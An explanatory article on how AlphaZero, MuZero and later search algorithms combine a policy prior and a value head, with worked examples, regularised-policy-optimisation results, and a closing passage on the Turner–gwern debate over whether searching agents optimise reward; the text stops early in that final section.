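# Policy prior and value head in search-based agents such as AlphaZero and MuZero

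## What the policy prior and the value head do in AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero and MuZero are programs from the AI laboratory DeepMind that learn games by playing them and choose their moves by looking ahead. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, starting from random play and with no knowledge beyond the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) then introduced MuZero, which learned the same three games and 57 Atari video games without access to the rules when planning.

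AlphaZero and MuZero each use a neural network with a tree search. The network has two outputs, called heads. The policy prior gives a probability for every possible move before any search (it is not a prior in the Bayesian sense). The value head estimates, as a single number, how the game will end from a given position. The search combines the two outputs to choose a move.

The policy prior and the value head can rank moves differently. In a hypothetical chess position, the policy prior gives move A a probability of 0.70, move B 0.20, and all other moves a combined 0.10. The value head evaluates the position after each move on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win), and rates A at +0.10 and B at +0.40. AlphaZero plays the move that its search visited most often, and neither the two probabilities nor the two values alone determine which move that is.

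### Reward, return, policy and value

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and receiving a numerical score. A reward is the score for one step. The return is the total of all rewards from now until the end, often with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. In board games, no reward arrives until the game is over, so the return is the result: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win.

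A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state is the expected return from it if play continues under a particular policy, so the same chess position has a different value for two grandmasters than for two beginners. In the usual notation, which Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also follows, *s* is a state, *a* is an action, π is a policy, and *V* and *Q* are value functions. *V* gives the value of a state, and *Q* gives the value of an action taken in a state.

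AlphaZero's network computes two outputs from a state *s*, $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where θ denotes the network's weights. The vector **p** is the policy prior, and *v* approximates the expected outcome *z* of the game from *s*. AlphaZero took this design from its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go. In AlphaGo Zero, the two heads share a deep stack of layers and separate only at the end. The policy head outputs 362 numbers, one for each point on the Go board and one for passing, and the value head outputs a number between −1 and +1.

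Earlier versions of AlphaGo used separate policy and value networks. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared this design with a single shared network, using the same set of self-play games for both. The shared network predicted moves slightly less accurately, but it had a lower value error and made the program stronger by around 600 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. Although the design is general, the trained weights are specific to one game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

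### One simulation, step by step

The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). It builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are moves. The tree grows one simulation at a time. Each simulation is a single pass down from the root that ends by evaluating a new position. Older MCTS programs evaluated a position by quickly playing the game out to the end. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero use the network instead.

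Each branch stores a prior probability *P*, a visit count *N*, a running total of values *W*, and the average *Q* = *W*/*N*. A simulation uses and updates these numbers in four steps.

The first is selection. Starting at the root, the search picks in each state the move with the highest score under the PUCT rule:

$$a = \arg\max_a \left[\, Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)} \,\right]$$

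- *Q(s,a)* is the average value that earlier simulations brought back after taking move *a* in state *s*. It starts at zero.
- *P(s,a)* is the policy prior for that move.
- *N(s,a)* is the number of simulations that have already taken the move, and the sum over *b* counts the visits to all moves in the same state.
- *c*<sub>puct</sub> is a constant that sets how much exploration the search does.

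The second term is a bonus that is large for moves with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as the search visits that move more. The choice of which move to explore depends mostly on the prior early in a search and on the averages later.

Selection continues down the tree until it reaches a position with no stored branches. Expansion then adds that position's legal moves to the tree, each with zero visits, zero value and the prior the network assigns it. Evaluation needs no second network call, because the call that produces the priors also returns *v*. If the game is already over under the rules, AlphaZero uses the real result instead of *v*.

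In the backup step, the search passes *v* back to the root. For each branch on the path, it adds one to the visit count, adds the value to the total and recomputes the average. The sign flips at each level because *v* rates the position for the player to move, and a good position for one player is bad for the other. AlphaZero averages the evaluations below a move, whereas traditional chess engines use the evaluation from the single line in which both sides play their best moves.

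We can apply the rule to the invented position with the constant set to 1.25, the base setting of the matching constant in MuZero. For simplicity, we assume that every pass through A returns a value of +0.10. On the first pass no move has been visited, so every move scores zero, and we give the tie to A because it has the highest prior. A then scores 0.10 + 1.25 × 0.70 × ½, or about 0.54, and B scores 1.25 × 0.20 = 0.25. The search picks A three more times. After A's fourth visit, B scores 0.50 and A scores 0.45, so the fifth pass expands B, and the value head's +0.40 enters the tree for the first time.

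The +0.40 therefore had no influence during the first four passes. The value head scores states rather than moves, so a move gets a value only when the search reaches the position it leads to and runs the network there. Until then, the move's *Q* is a placeholder of zero, and the policy prior alone determines how soon the search tries the move.

A different network could avoid this. In *Three-Head Neural Network Architecture for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018), Gao, Müller and Hayward added a third head that estimates the value of every move from the current position in a single call. They wanted to make search more efficient by letting it back up a value for a position it has not yet expanded. They tested the network on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. The third head predicted results about as accurately as an ordinary value head, and the program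 that used it played better than a two-headed one. AlphaZero and MuZero have no such output, so saying that their value head "favours B" is shorthand for saying that someone has applied it to the position after each move and compared the results.

### From visit counts to a move

When the simulations run out, the search converts the visits at the root, *s*₀, into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s_0) = \frac{N(s_0,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s_0,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

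The temperature τ controls how strongly move selection favours the most-visited move. At τ = 1, each move's probability is its share of the visits. As τ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the most-visited move. AlphaZero samples moves in proportion to their visits during training, which keeps its games varied, and plays the most-visited move in matches.

Neither the prior nor any value appears in this formula. Both heads influence the move only through their effect on how the search distributes its visits, and the weight each carries depends on how long the search runs. The one exception is that AlphaGo Zero used the value estimates directly to decide when to resign, which it did when the value of the root and the value of its best move both fell below a threshold.

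### What each head learns

Training fits the network to the games that the program plays against itself. In each of those games AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move. For every position the program keeps the visit distribution π from the search and, once the game has ended, the result *z*. It then adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

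The squared term trains the value head to predict the outcome of the game. The middle term, a cross-entropy, trains the policy prior to match the visit distribution. The last term keeps the weights small, and its *c* is unrelated to the constant in the PUCT rule.

The two targets come from the same games, but no term in the loss compares **p** with *v*. A network can lower both errors and still have positions where its two heads rank different moves highest. Gao and colleagues added a penalty to their loss for inconsistency between the value of a state and the values of its moves, but this penalty does not include the policy. In AlphaZero, the value head can affect what the prior learns only through the layers they share and through the search, whose visit counts depend on *v* and become the prior's next target.

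In reinforcement learning, this cycle is called policy iteration. It alternates between estimating the value of the current policy and improving that policy. Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's search as doing both. The search improves on the raw prior, and the value head learns from the results of games played with search.

The value head therefore predicts the result of play with search, not of play straight from the prior. In AlphaGo Zero, the final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played the move with the highest prior, without any lookahead, and 5,185 with search. On this scale, a gap of 200 points means that the stronger side wins about three games in four. A position that the value head rates at +0.40 might be a poor one for a program playing from the prior alone, which could miss the moves that make it good.

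The value head learns to predict the results of self-play games, not of perfect play. In those games AlphaZero samples some moves that are not its first choice, and it adds random noise to the priors at the root so that neglected moves get tried. (In AlphaGo Zero the noise made up a quarter of the root prior.) The self-play players were also much weaker than the AlphaZero that used the value head in matches, where the search ran far longer than in training. At the 80,000 positions per second that Silver and colleagues report for chess, the minute allowed for each match move covers almost five million positions.

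### What MuZero replaces

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out the position after a move, list the legal moves, and recognise the end of the game. MuZero's search uses a learned model for all three tasks. The model has three functions. The first turns past observations, such as a board or a series of screen images, into an internal state. The second takes an internal state and a candidate action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next internal state. The third computes the policy prior and the value from any internal state, as AlphaZero's network does from a board.

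MuZero's internal states need not resemble real positions. Training evaluates only the rewards, values and priors predicted from them, over five steps at a time, with a loss that adds a reward term to AlphaZero's two. MuZero still uses the real environment to find the legal moves at the root. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the network to give impossible moves a negligible prior. It also searches past the end of a game, where the value head should have learned to keep predicting the final result. AlphaZero's search replaces *v* with the true result whenever it reaches checkmate, but MuZero's does not, so the quality of its search also depends on the model's accuracy.

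MuZero keeps the PUCT rule almost unchanged. Schrittwieser and colleagues let the exploration constant grow slightly with the number of visits, by about 0.04 over a search of 800 simulations, and rescale *Q* to between 0 and 1 because Atari scores have no fixed limit.

A larger difference concerns what the value head learns from. In board games its target is still the final result. Atari games can last half an hour, so there the target covers ten steps of real reward and then falls back on an estimate:

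$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}, \qquad n = 10$$

Here *u* is the observed reward, γ is the discount factor (0.997 in these experiments) and ν is the value that the search computed ten steps later. That value depends on earlier outputs of the value head, so in Atari the value head is trained partly on observed rewards and partly on its own processed estimates. In chess, every target is the result of a finished game.

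### Three gaps

People who ask whether an agent "follows its values" may have any of three comparisons in mind, and the answers can differ.

Head disagreement occurs when, before any search, the policy prior favours one move and the value head, applied to the resulting states, favours another. The invented position is an example. Disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that either head is faulty. The prior was trained to imitate searches of 800 simulations, so it may reflect tactics that comparing positions one move ahead does not reveal. The prior may also lag behind a value head that has already improved.

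Value-goal divergence is a gap between what the value estimate rates highly and what the agent's behaviour pursues. A single move is weak evidence of it. If the value head at first rates move B above move A, but the search finds that B loses a piece three moves later, the program may play A. This goes against the value head's first estimate of B, but only because the value head gave lower estimates to later positions in the same line. Divergence would be a pattern in which the agent repeatedly steers towards states that its own value estimate rates below others it could reach.

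Value error is the difference between the value head's estimate and the return that the agent could obtain. It is hard to measure because nobody knows the obtainable return of a chess or Go position outside solved endgames. Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero's value head on games between human professionals and found a mean squared error of about 0.18, on a scale where a constant forecast of zero would score 0.25. Much of that error must come from the human players, who win and lose for reasons that cannot be predicted from the board. Even a perfect forecast of self-play results would leave some value error. For example, if a position is theoretically won but AlphaZero never finds the win, a forecast of zero can match AlphaZero's results but still underestimate the obtainable return.

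Any of these gaps can occur without the others. Both heads may score A highest and the program may play it, even though the position after A is lost. The only fault in that case is value error. In another case, the value head would correctly rate B highest, but B's prior is so low that the search never expands it, so the agent plays another move. If this happened in many positions, it would count as value-goal divergence with an accurate value head.

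### Agents that act without a search

Many other reinforcement-learning agents also have a policy and a value estimate, and use them quite differently. In an actor-critic agent the policy is known as the actor and the value estimate as the critic. Bista groups two widely used algorithms, PPO and SAC, with this family. In its basic form, the actor takes an action, the environment returns a reward *r* and a new state *s′*, and the critic supplies the yardstick:

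$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

If δ is positive, the action went better than the critic predicted, and training makes the actor more likely to take it again. A negative δ has the opposite effect. The critic improves at the same time by moving its estimate for *s* towards what actually followed.

All of this happens during training. When the finished agent acts, it normally runs the actor alone, though some designs keep the critic to rank a handful of candidate actions. In the usual case, the critic affects actions only through what the actor learned from it, and it can't correct anything the actor learned badly.

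Without its value head, AlphaZero's search would have only the results of finished games to average, and in most positions the end of the game is too far ahead for the search to reach. The search uses value estimates in every decision, including in positions that never came up in training. When AlphaGo Zero's network played without lookahead, at a rating of 3,055, its value head could still evaluate every position, but the evaluations didn't affect its moves, so it played like an actor without its critic.

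## How search settles a conflict between the two heads

When the policy prior favours one move and the values favour another, AlphaZero keeps following the PUCT rule, with no separate step for choosing between them. The visit counts end up somewhere between what the prior and the values suggest. Engineers had designed the rule by hand, and researchers only partly understood why it worked. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill, Altché and colleagues, 2020) showed that the visit counts approximate the policy that maximises average search value minus a penalty for departing from the prior.

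### The objective behind the visit counts

Written out for one position, the policy that the visits approximate is

$$\bar{\pi} = \arg\max_{y}\left[\,\sum_a y(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda_N \sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{y(a)}\,\right]$$

Here *y* is any probability distribution over the moves, *P* is the policy prior and *Q* is the search value. The first sum is the average search value of a move drawn from *y*. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far *y* is from the prior. It is zero when the two are equal, and it grows without limit as *y*'s probability for a move that the prior supports approaches zero.

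With no penalty, the best *y* would put everything on the move with the highest *Q*. With an enormous penalty, it would copy the prior. The balance depends on the multiplier

$$\lambda_N = c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N}$$

where *N* is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, |*A*| is the number of moves and *c* is the exploration constant from the PUCT rule. Once *N* is much larger than |*A*|, the multiplier is close to *c*/√*N*, so four times as many simulations halve the weight of the prior. (Strictly, λ rises until *N* equals the number of moves and only then starts to fall.)

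The problem has an exact solution:

$$\bar{\pi}(a) = \frac{\lambda_N\,P(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}$$

The number α makes the shares add up to one and is always greater than the highest *Q*. A move's share is therefore proportional to its prior and increases as the move's search value approaches α.

The formula follows from the condition that, at the optimum, shifting a little probability from one move to another gains nothing. This requires *Q*(*a*) + λ*P*(*a*)/π̄(*a*) to have the same value, α, for every move. The expression is the PUCT score with the ideal share in place of the visit share. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) therefore describes the solution as the policy that makes all the PUCT scores equal. Ordinary search moves towards the same state, because each visit to the highest-scoring move shrinks its bonus and brings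 its score closer to the others.

Every position in the tree has its own *N* and so its own λ. In a one-minute chess search of almost five million positions, λ at the root would be about 0.0006 if *c* stayed at 1.25. Most positions deeper in the tree get only a few visits, so the prior still has a strong influence there.

### A favourite and an outsider

Suppose a position has two moves. One has a prior of 0.95 and a search value of 0.0, and the other has a prior of 0.05 and a search value of 0.2. The constant *c* is 1.25, and both search values stay fixed, though they would change in a real search.

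At 100 simulations, λ is 1.25 × 10/102, or about 0.1225, and the shares add up to one when α is about 0.2135. The favourite's share is then 0.1225 × 0.95/0.2135, or about 55%, and the outsider's is 0.1225 × 0.05/0.0135, or about 45%. The table gives the outsider's share at four budgets, both for this value gap and for a smaller gap of 0.1.

| Simulations | λ | Outsider's share, gap 0.2 | Outsider's share, gap 0.1 |
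|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.329 | 11% | 7% |
| 50 | 0.170 | 29% | 11% |
| 100 | 0.123 | 45% | 16% |
| 800 | 0.044 | 79% | 60% |

The lower-prior move overtakes the higher-prior one at about 123 simulations when the value gap is 0.2, and at about 503 when it is 0.1. In general, for two moves, the lower-prior move catches up when λ equals the value gap divided by twice the difference in priors. Since λ falls roughly as 1/√*N*, halving the value gap roughly quadruples the number of simulations needed to overcome the same prior.

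The number of simulations can therefore determine whether the agent plays the move with the higher prior or the one with the higher value. If the moves differ in value by 0.1, an agent that plays its most-visited move would choose the higher-prior move after 100 simulations and the higher-value move after 800, with the same network and search values.

The favourite's share of visits also never reaches zero. It shrinks only as 1/√*N*, and would still be about 6% after 10,000 simulations. Frankston and Howard show the same pattern with two slot machines that pay +1 or −1, one winning 60% of the time and the other 40%. With equal priors, the PUCT rule keeps selecting the worse machine, though at a rate that falls as 1/√*N*.

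### What the propositions prove

Grill and colleagues prove two propositions linking the PUCT rule to this objective. Both hold for any visit counts and search values, provided the prior gives every move a nonzero probability. When computing the visit shares, they add one visit to every move to avoid dividing by zero.

PUCT selects the move whose extra visits would raise the objective fastest if visit counts could grow by tiny fractions (Proposition 1). The search thus climbs the objective greedily, one whole visit at a time. The derivative treats *Q* and λ as constants, although the simulation that follows will change both.

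Proposition 2 states that the search always gives the next simulation to a move whose visit share is at or below its share in the exact solution. The proof rewrites the PUCT rule as a comparison of how under-visited the moves are. Visit shares and exact-solution shares each sum to one, so at least one move must be at or below its exact-solution share, and the rule picks such a move.

These propositions don't establish how close the two distributions are at any given moment. To bound the difference, Grill and colleagues assume that the exact solution stays constant during the search. Under this assumption, the largest difference between a visit share and an ideal share is at most (|*A*| − 1)/(|*A*| + *N*). With two moves and 100 simulations, the bound is about one percentage point. With the 362 moves of an empty Go board and 800 simulations, it is 31 points. This is a weak guarantee, although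 no single move can exceed its ideal share by more than the equivalent of about one visit.

In a real search the solution changes, because new evaluations change *Q* and every simulation changes λ. The formal bound doesn't cover that case or the table above, where *Q* is fixed but λ still changes. The visits in the table's example can still stay close to the exact solution. Running the PUCT rule by hand on the fixed values gives the outsider one of the first ten simulations, or 10%, compared with 11% in the exact solution. A real AlphaZero search wouldn't visit the outsider until about the twentieth simulation, because it counts an unvisited move's value as zero.

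The propositions also don't establish whether the search values are right. They describe how the search weighs the prior against *Q*, which may be wrong.

### Replacing the visits with the exact solution

If the visit distribution only approximates π̄, an agent could compute π̄ directly and use it instead. Grill and colleagues expected this to help most in short searches, for three reasons.

Visit counts adjust slowly when a move's value changes. Suppose that, after 100 simulations in the example, the search found something that raised the outsider's value from 0.2 to 0.8. The exact solution would immediately give the outsider 86%, while the visit distribution would need about 280 more simulations, all on the outsider, to reach the same share. Visit counts are also coarse. After five simulations, a move can have 0% or 20% of the visits, but not the 9% that the exact solution gives the outsider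 at that budget. Finally, the prior is trained on the visit distribution, so a search that never tries a move can't raise that move's prior.

They tested the idea on a scaled-down MuZero, with smaller networks and 4 past observations as input instead of 32. Their modified agent, called ALL, used the exact solution in three places: to choose moves in the game (ACT), to choose branches inside the tree (SEARCH) and as the training target for the prior (LEARN). They tuned the settings for ordinary MuZero on the Atari game Ms Pacman and left them unchanged for the variants, so the tuning didn't favour the new method.

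On Ms Pacman, averaged over eight training runs, ALL scored only marginally higher than the other agent with 50 simulations per move. With five simulations, both did worse, but ALL learned faster and reached a clearly higher score. The gap had mostly closed by 24 simulations, which is enough for the search to try every action at least once, since Atari games have at most 18 actions.

In the ablation, which turned on one change at a time, the gains had different causes at the two budgets. With five simulations, most of the gain came from LEARN. That fits the argument about coarse counts, since a target made of five visits is noisy to imitate. With 50 simulations, LEARN and ACT made no noticeable difference, and most of ALL's advantage came from SEARCH. Grill and colleagues suggest this is because positions deeper in the tree have few visits even when the root has many.

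They also tested simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, where the agent sees only camera images. In Cheetah Run, which had 30 effective actions after they divided each joint's range into five steps, ALL was better at low budgets. With 50 simulations it learned faster but reached the same final level. They report final scores for four of these tasks, each averaged over only three runs. The scores are close in three tasks (in Cheetah Run, for instance, 887 for MuZero and 882 for ALL) and further apart in Walker Run (533 for MuZero and 644 for ALL). These results support the theory's specific prediction that visits and the exact solution become interchangeable as the budget grows. They are weaker evidence that the exact solution makes a better agent when simulations are plentiful.

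### How a search can make the policy worse

An agent that searches should do at least as well as it would by sampling moves from its prior. In reinforcement learning this requirement is called policy improvement. For a single decision, with *q* the true value of each move and π′ the policy after search, it means

$$\sum_a \pi'(a)\,q(a) \;\ge\; \sum_a P(a)\,q(a)$$

*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) uses a three-move example to show that common search heuristics can do worse than the policy prior. The moves have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and true values of 0, 0 and 1. Sampling from the prior earns 0.2 on average, because it picks the third move one time in five. A search that examines only the two moves with the highest priors and plays the better one earns 0, because it misses the third move.

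AlphaZero's own rule does the same here. With two simulations and no noise, the search visits the first move and then the second, so each gets half the visits. If the agent acts on those visits, it gets no reward. If the network trains on them, the third move, which is the only one worth playing, has a target of zero, so training lowers its prior.

The search fails in this example because it never examined the third move and treated it as worthless. The value estimates are exact for every move it did examine. Danihelka and colleagues point out that AlphaZero's root noise doesn't guarantee an improvement either, since it can worsen a prior that was already optimal.

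Grill and colleagues' exact solution doesn't have this weakness if it has a correct value for every move. The prior is one of the candidate policies, and its penalty is zero, so the policy that maximizes the objective must have an average value at least as high as the prior's. But a short search has no values for most moves, so the agent has to fill in the missing ones.

### Gumbel MuZero

Danihelka and colleagues redesigned the search to meet the improvement requirement. Their agents, Gumbel AlphaZero and Gumbel MuZero, are named after the Gumbel distribution. The policy head computes a raw score for each move, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Adding an independent random number *g* from the Gumbel distribution to each logit and taking the move with the highest total samples a move with exactly the prior's probabilities. Taking the top *n* totals gives *n*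 different moves, sampled without replacement.

The search works in three steps.

1. It draws one Gumbel number for each move and keeps the moves with the highest *g* + logit.
2. It spends its simulations on those moves to estimate their values.
3. It plays the move with the highest *g* + logit + σ(*Q*), reusing the same Gumbel numbers. The function σ can be any function that increases with *Q*.

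The improvement proof compares steps 1 and 3. Before the agent considers any values, the move with the highest *g* + logit is a sample from the prior. Adding σ(*Q*) can change the top move only to one with a higher *Q*. For every draw of the Gumbel numbers, the agent therefore plays a move at least as good as the prior's, so it also does at least as well on average.

In the three-move example with two simulations, the third move is among the two sampled moves about 49% of the time. If σ gives enough weight to *Q*, the agent plays the third move whenever it is sampled and earns about 0.49 on average, compared with 0.2 for the prior and 0 for the search over the two most probable moves.

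For training, Danihelka and colleagues use a policy defined over all the moves:

$$\pi' = \text{softmax}\big(\text{logits} + \sigma(Q)\big), \qquad \sigma(Q) = \big(c_{\text{visit}} + \max_b N(b)\big)\,c_{\text{scale}}\,Q$$

The softmax turns scores into probabilities, so adding σ(*Q*) to a logit multiplies that move's prior by *e* to the power σ(*Q*). For unvisited moves, the formula uses an estimate of the prior policy's average value, so that these moves are neither favored nor penalized. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) warns that this can leave a lot of probability on unexamined moves. The resulting policy is sound as a training target but risky to act on where one bad move ends the game, and the paper's proposed method plays only moves the search has visited.

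Swapping the two distributions inside the KL penalty of Grill and colleagues' objective gives the same softmax form. With the same λ, the outsider in the two-move example would need about 335 simulations to overtake the favourite, rather than 123. After that, the favourite's share would fall much faster, to about two in a million at 10,000 simulations, compared with 6% under AlphaZero's version. Frankston and Howard like the simplicity of the softmax form but suspect that it penalises the least-favoured moves too much.

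Gumbel MuZero doesn't use that λ, and its own scale shifts weight to the values much sooner. For Go and chess, *c*<sub>visit</sub> is 50 and *c*<sub>scale</sub> is 1, applied to values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the rescaling reduces the gap from 0.2 to 0.1. After one visit to each move, the outsider's odds grow by a factor of *e*<sup>5.1</sup>, or about 164, and its share rises from 5% to about 90%. With the *c*<sub>scale</sub> of 0.1 that Danihelka and colleagues chose for Atari, the same rescaled gap would raise the move's share only to about 8%.

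The proof holds for any increasing σ when the values are exact, so it gives no reason to prefer one of these settings over another. The right scale depends on how accurate the agent's values are. On Beam Rider, an Atari game whose screen doesn't show everything that matters, Gumbel MuZero did worse when a large *c*<sub>scale</sub> gave the prior too little weight. On 9×9 Go, where both players see the whole board, its performance was not very sensitive to the scale.

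Gumbel MuZero also changes how simulations are allocated at the root. The PUCT rule descends from methods for a gambler who pays for every pull of a slot machine and so wants each one to be good. In a search, only the move finally played counts, so examining a bad move carries no penalty. Gumbel MuZero therefore uses Sequential Halving, which divides the simulations into equal rounds, visits all the remaining candidates equally often in each round, and then drops the worse half. With 200 simulations and 16 candidates, each candidate gets about three visits in the first round, and the last two get about 25 each in the final round.

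In 9×9 Go, ordinary MuZero failed to learn when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. Both used 800 simulations in the evaluation games, and the curves come from two training runs. On Ms Pacman, MuZero failed with four or fewer simulations, and Gumbel MuZero again learned with two. With 400 simulations, Gumbel MuZero matched or exceeded MuZero on full-size Go. As we would expect from the counterexample, the ordinary search failed when it had few simulations relative to the number of moves. Danihelka and colleagues say that AlphaZero works well when it has many simulations.

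### What the guarantee depends on

All the improvement proofs above assume that the search evaluates moves correctly. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026), which builds on Gumbel MuZero, lists reliable value estimates and correct backups among the requirements for the guarantee. A trained value head's estimates are not perfectly reliable, and a learned model can make the backups incorrect.

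*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz et al., 2026) distinguishes greedification from policy improvement. A rule is a greedification if the new policy has a higher average *Q* than the old one, according to the agent's current *Q*. It is a policy improvement if the new policy earns a higher return. Greedification implies policy improvement when *Q* is exact, but not in general.

In the two-move example, the shift towards the outsider at 800 simulations raises the average search value from 0.01 to about 0.16. Suppose the search has misjudged the outsider, whose true value is −0.2. The average return then falls from −0.01 to about −0.16, even though the search value rose. The search has carried out the optimisation correctly but made the agent worse by moving away from a prior that was right. A larger penalty for leaving the prior would have reduced the loss, so the prior also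 gives partial protection against errors in a learned model.

### Optimised policies throughout the tree

Grill and colleagues' SEARCH variant uses the exact solution to decide where to go next in the tree. RMCTS, an algorithm by Frankston and Howard, uses it to calculate the values passed back up the tree. Ordinary MCTS weights each line below a move by how often the search visited it. RMCTS works from the end of each line back to the root. At every position it computes the exact solution, which Frankston and Howard call the optimised posterior policy, and uses its probabilities as the weights.

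In a one-player game used to illustrate RMCTS, going left ends the game with a score of 1, and going right leads to a second choice, between −3 and 2. The prior is 50–50 at both choices. If the search weighted the two outcomes of the second choice by the prior, going right would be worth −0.5 and the agent would go left. With about 1,000 simulations, RMCTS gives the −3 a probability of only 0.4%, so going right is worth 1.98. The policy at the root then goes right 98.4% of the time. Settling the conflict between prior and value lower in the tree thus changes the values used at the root.

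The tradeoff is that RMCTS builds a less flexible tree, because it allocates simulations in proportion to the prior, regardless of the values found so far. Since the shape of the tree is known in advance, RMCTS can evaluate all the positions at one depth in a single batch, which suits graphics processors. On a desktop computer, it searched one Othello position with 1,024 simulations in 8.9 milliseconds, compared with 390 for the ordinary search. When both searched 64 positions at once, as they would in training, the speed advantage at 1,024 simulations fell to 6.6 times.

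With the same network and 256 simulations each, RMCTS lost to the ordinary search by an average of four discs over 64 games of Othello. With 512 simulations against 256, it won by an average of 7.2 discs and still took less than a tenth of the time. Frankston and Howard attribute the loss at equal budgets to the fixed tree, which seems likely, though they didn't isolate the cause and 64 games is a small match. If they are right, the exact formula doesn't fully replace PUCT visits, which direct the search towards moves whose values look promising and so improve the *Q* that the formula depends on. In training, RMCTS produced networks of similar quality in about a third of the time.

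Other researchers have used the optimisation view to design new selection rules. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) reverses the argument by starting from an exploration bonus that has no prior and deriving a matching rule that has one. Applying this method to a bonus that accounts for the spread of each move's results gave two new rules, which outperformed PUCT on several benchmarks without extra computation.

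Oren and colleagues change how strongly each value counts. Gumbel MuZero multiplies every *Q* at a position by the same number, based on the visits to the most-visited move. A move with one visit thus gets the same trust as a move with a hundred. Oren and colleagues call this a heuristic and replace it with

$$\pi'(a) \propto P(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat{A}(a)}{\eta(a)}\right), \qquad \eta(a) = \beta\,\frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2(a)}{\tau^2}$$

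The advantage *Â*(*a*) is the move's estimated value minus the prior policy's average value, and σ²(*a*) is the uncertainty of that estimate, calculated from the number of visits. (This σ is unrelated to the function in Gumbel MuZero.) The constants β and τ set the overall strength of the prior and the expected size of the advantages. A move's probability can depart far from its prior only if the search has explored the move well.

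They added this rule to Gumbel AlphaZero and trained five agents with it and five without it on 9×9 Go. The agents with the rule were stronger by about 108 Elo points on average. They then gave all the agents an extra output that predicts a value for every move, much like the third head of Gao and colleagues. This helped the agents with the rule and hurt those without it, and the gap grew to 277 points. The predictions are noisy, so an agent benefits from them only if it can distinguish the reliable ones from the unreliable ones.

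The derivation assumes that errors in *Q* are random and average out to zero. If so, a move's value becomes more reliable with more visits, and the agent can safely let it outweigh the prior. But if the value head consistently overestimates a type of position, more visits to such positions will reduce the estimated uncertainty without removing the error, and the rule will give more weight to the wrong value.

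## Whether a searching agent pursues the reward or its own value estimate

If the value head consistently overrates a type of position, AlphaZero may steer towards such positions even when they lead to losses. It would then be pursuing its own value estimate instead of the reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, denies that AlphaZero as a whole optimises the reward. The pseudonymous writer gwern holds that it does, because search corrects the network's mistakes.

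Value-goal divergence, measured against the raw value head, could be greater in an agent that reliably pursues the reward than in one that doesn't. If search recovers the true result of a game, the agent's moves will depart from the value head's estimates wherever those are wrong. If search mostly amplifies the value head, the agent's moves will stay close to those estimates even where they are wrong.

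### The exchange between Turner and gwern

The argument took place in the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024). In that post, Turner described reward functions as tools for controlling how training updates a network. On this account, training a system with reward doesn't by itself produce a system that seeks reward.

Turner had argued this at length in an earlier post, *Reward is not the optimization target*. The post predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning won't come to value their reward signal for its own sake as their main goal. It also argues that, unlike a utility function, reward doesn't express how good an outcome is and only changes the network. The post compares this to eating pizza with friends, where the taste releases reward in the brain and the brain then works out which thoughts and decisions to credit. Someone might then want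 more pizza, or more evenings with friends, without ever wanting the reward signal.

gwern objected that this analysis fits algorithms such as PPO, whose agents act straight from a policy, and treats agents that plan as an annoying exception. Humans plan, and gwern expects advanced AI to plan as well, so the exception may be the case that matters most.

gwern argues that AlphaZero's tree search is optimal in the limit. As the tree grows, it converges on the complete game tree, with the true reward at the end of every line, so errors in the value head eventually stop affecting the result. In this argument, the network is only a cache of earlier search results that makes later searches faster, and caching doesn't change what a function computes. gwern also pointed out that MCTS programs give up pieces or territory when ahead to make the win more certain, and take big risks when behind. An agent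 that valued captured pieces for their own sake wouldn't do this.

Turner replied that training an evaluator on a reward signal and then searching with it doesn't make the whole system optimise that signal. The system might optimise something that correlated with reward during training, such as winning, capturing pieces or something stranger. Turner accepts that some agents do optimise reward, such as a search that scores its leaves (the positions where simulations end) with the real reward. Another example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, which chooses actions by calculating expected reward across all computable environments. Turner's test is whether most of the optimisation comes from explicit search on an explicit reward. Turner thinks AlphaZero fails this test, partly because its network plays extremely well without search.

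gwern's answer was that the value estimates themselves come from the reward. The system corrects them as it searches further and trains longer, so the reward wins in the end.

### Why unlimited search finds the true result

gwern's claim about the limit is right for AlphaZero under three conditions. The search must use the exact rules, the prior must give every legal move a probability above zero, and every line must reach a finished game after a limited number of moves.

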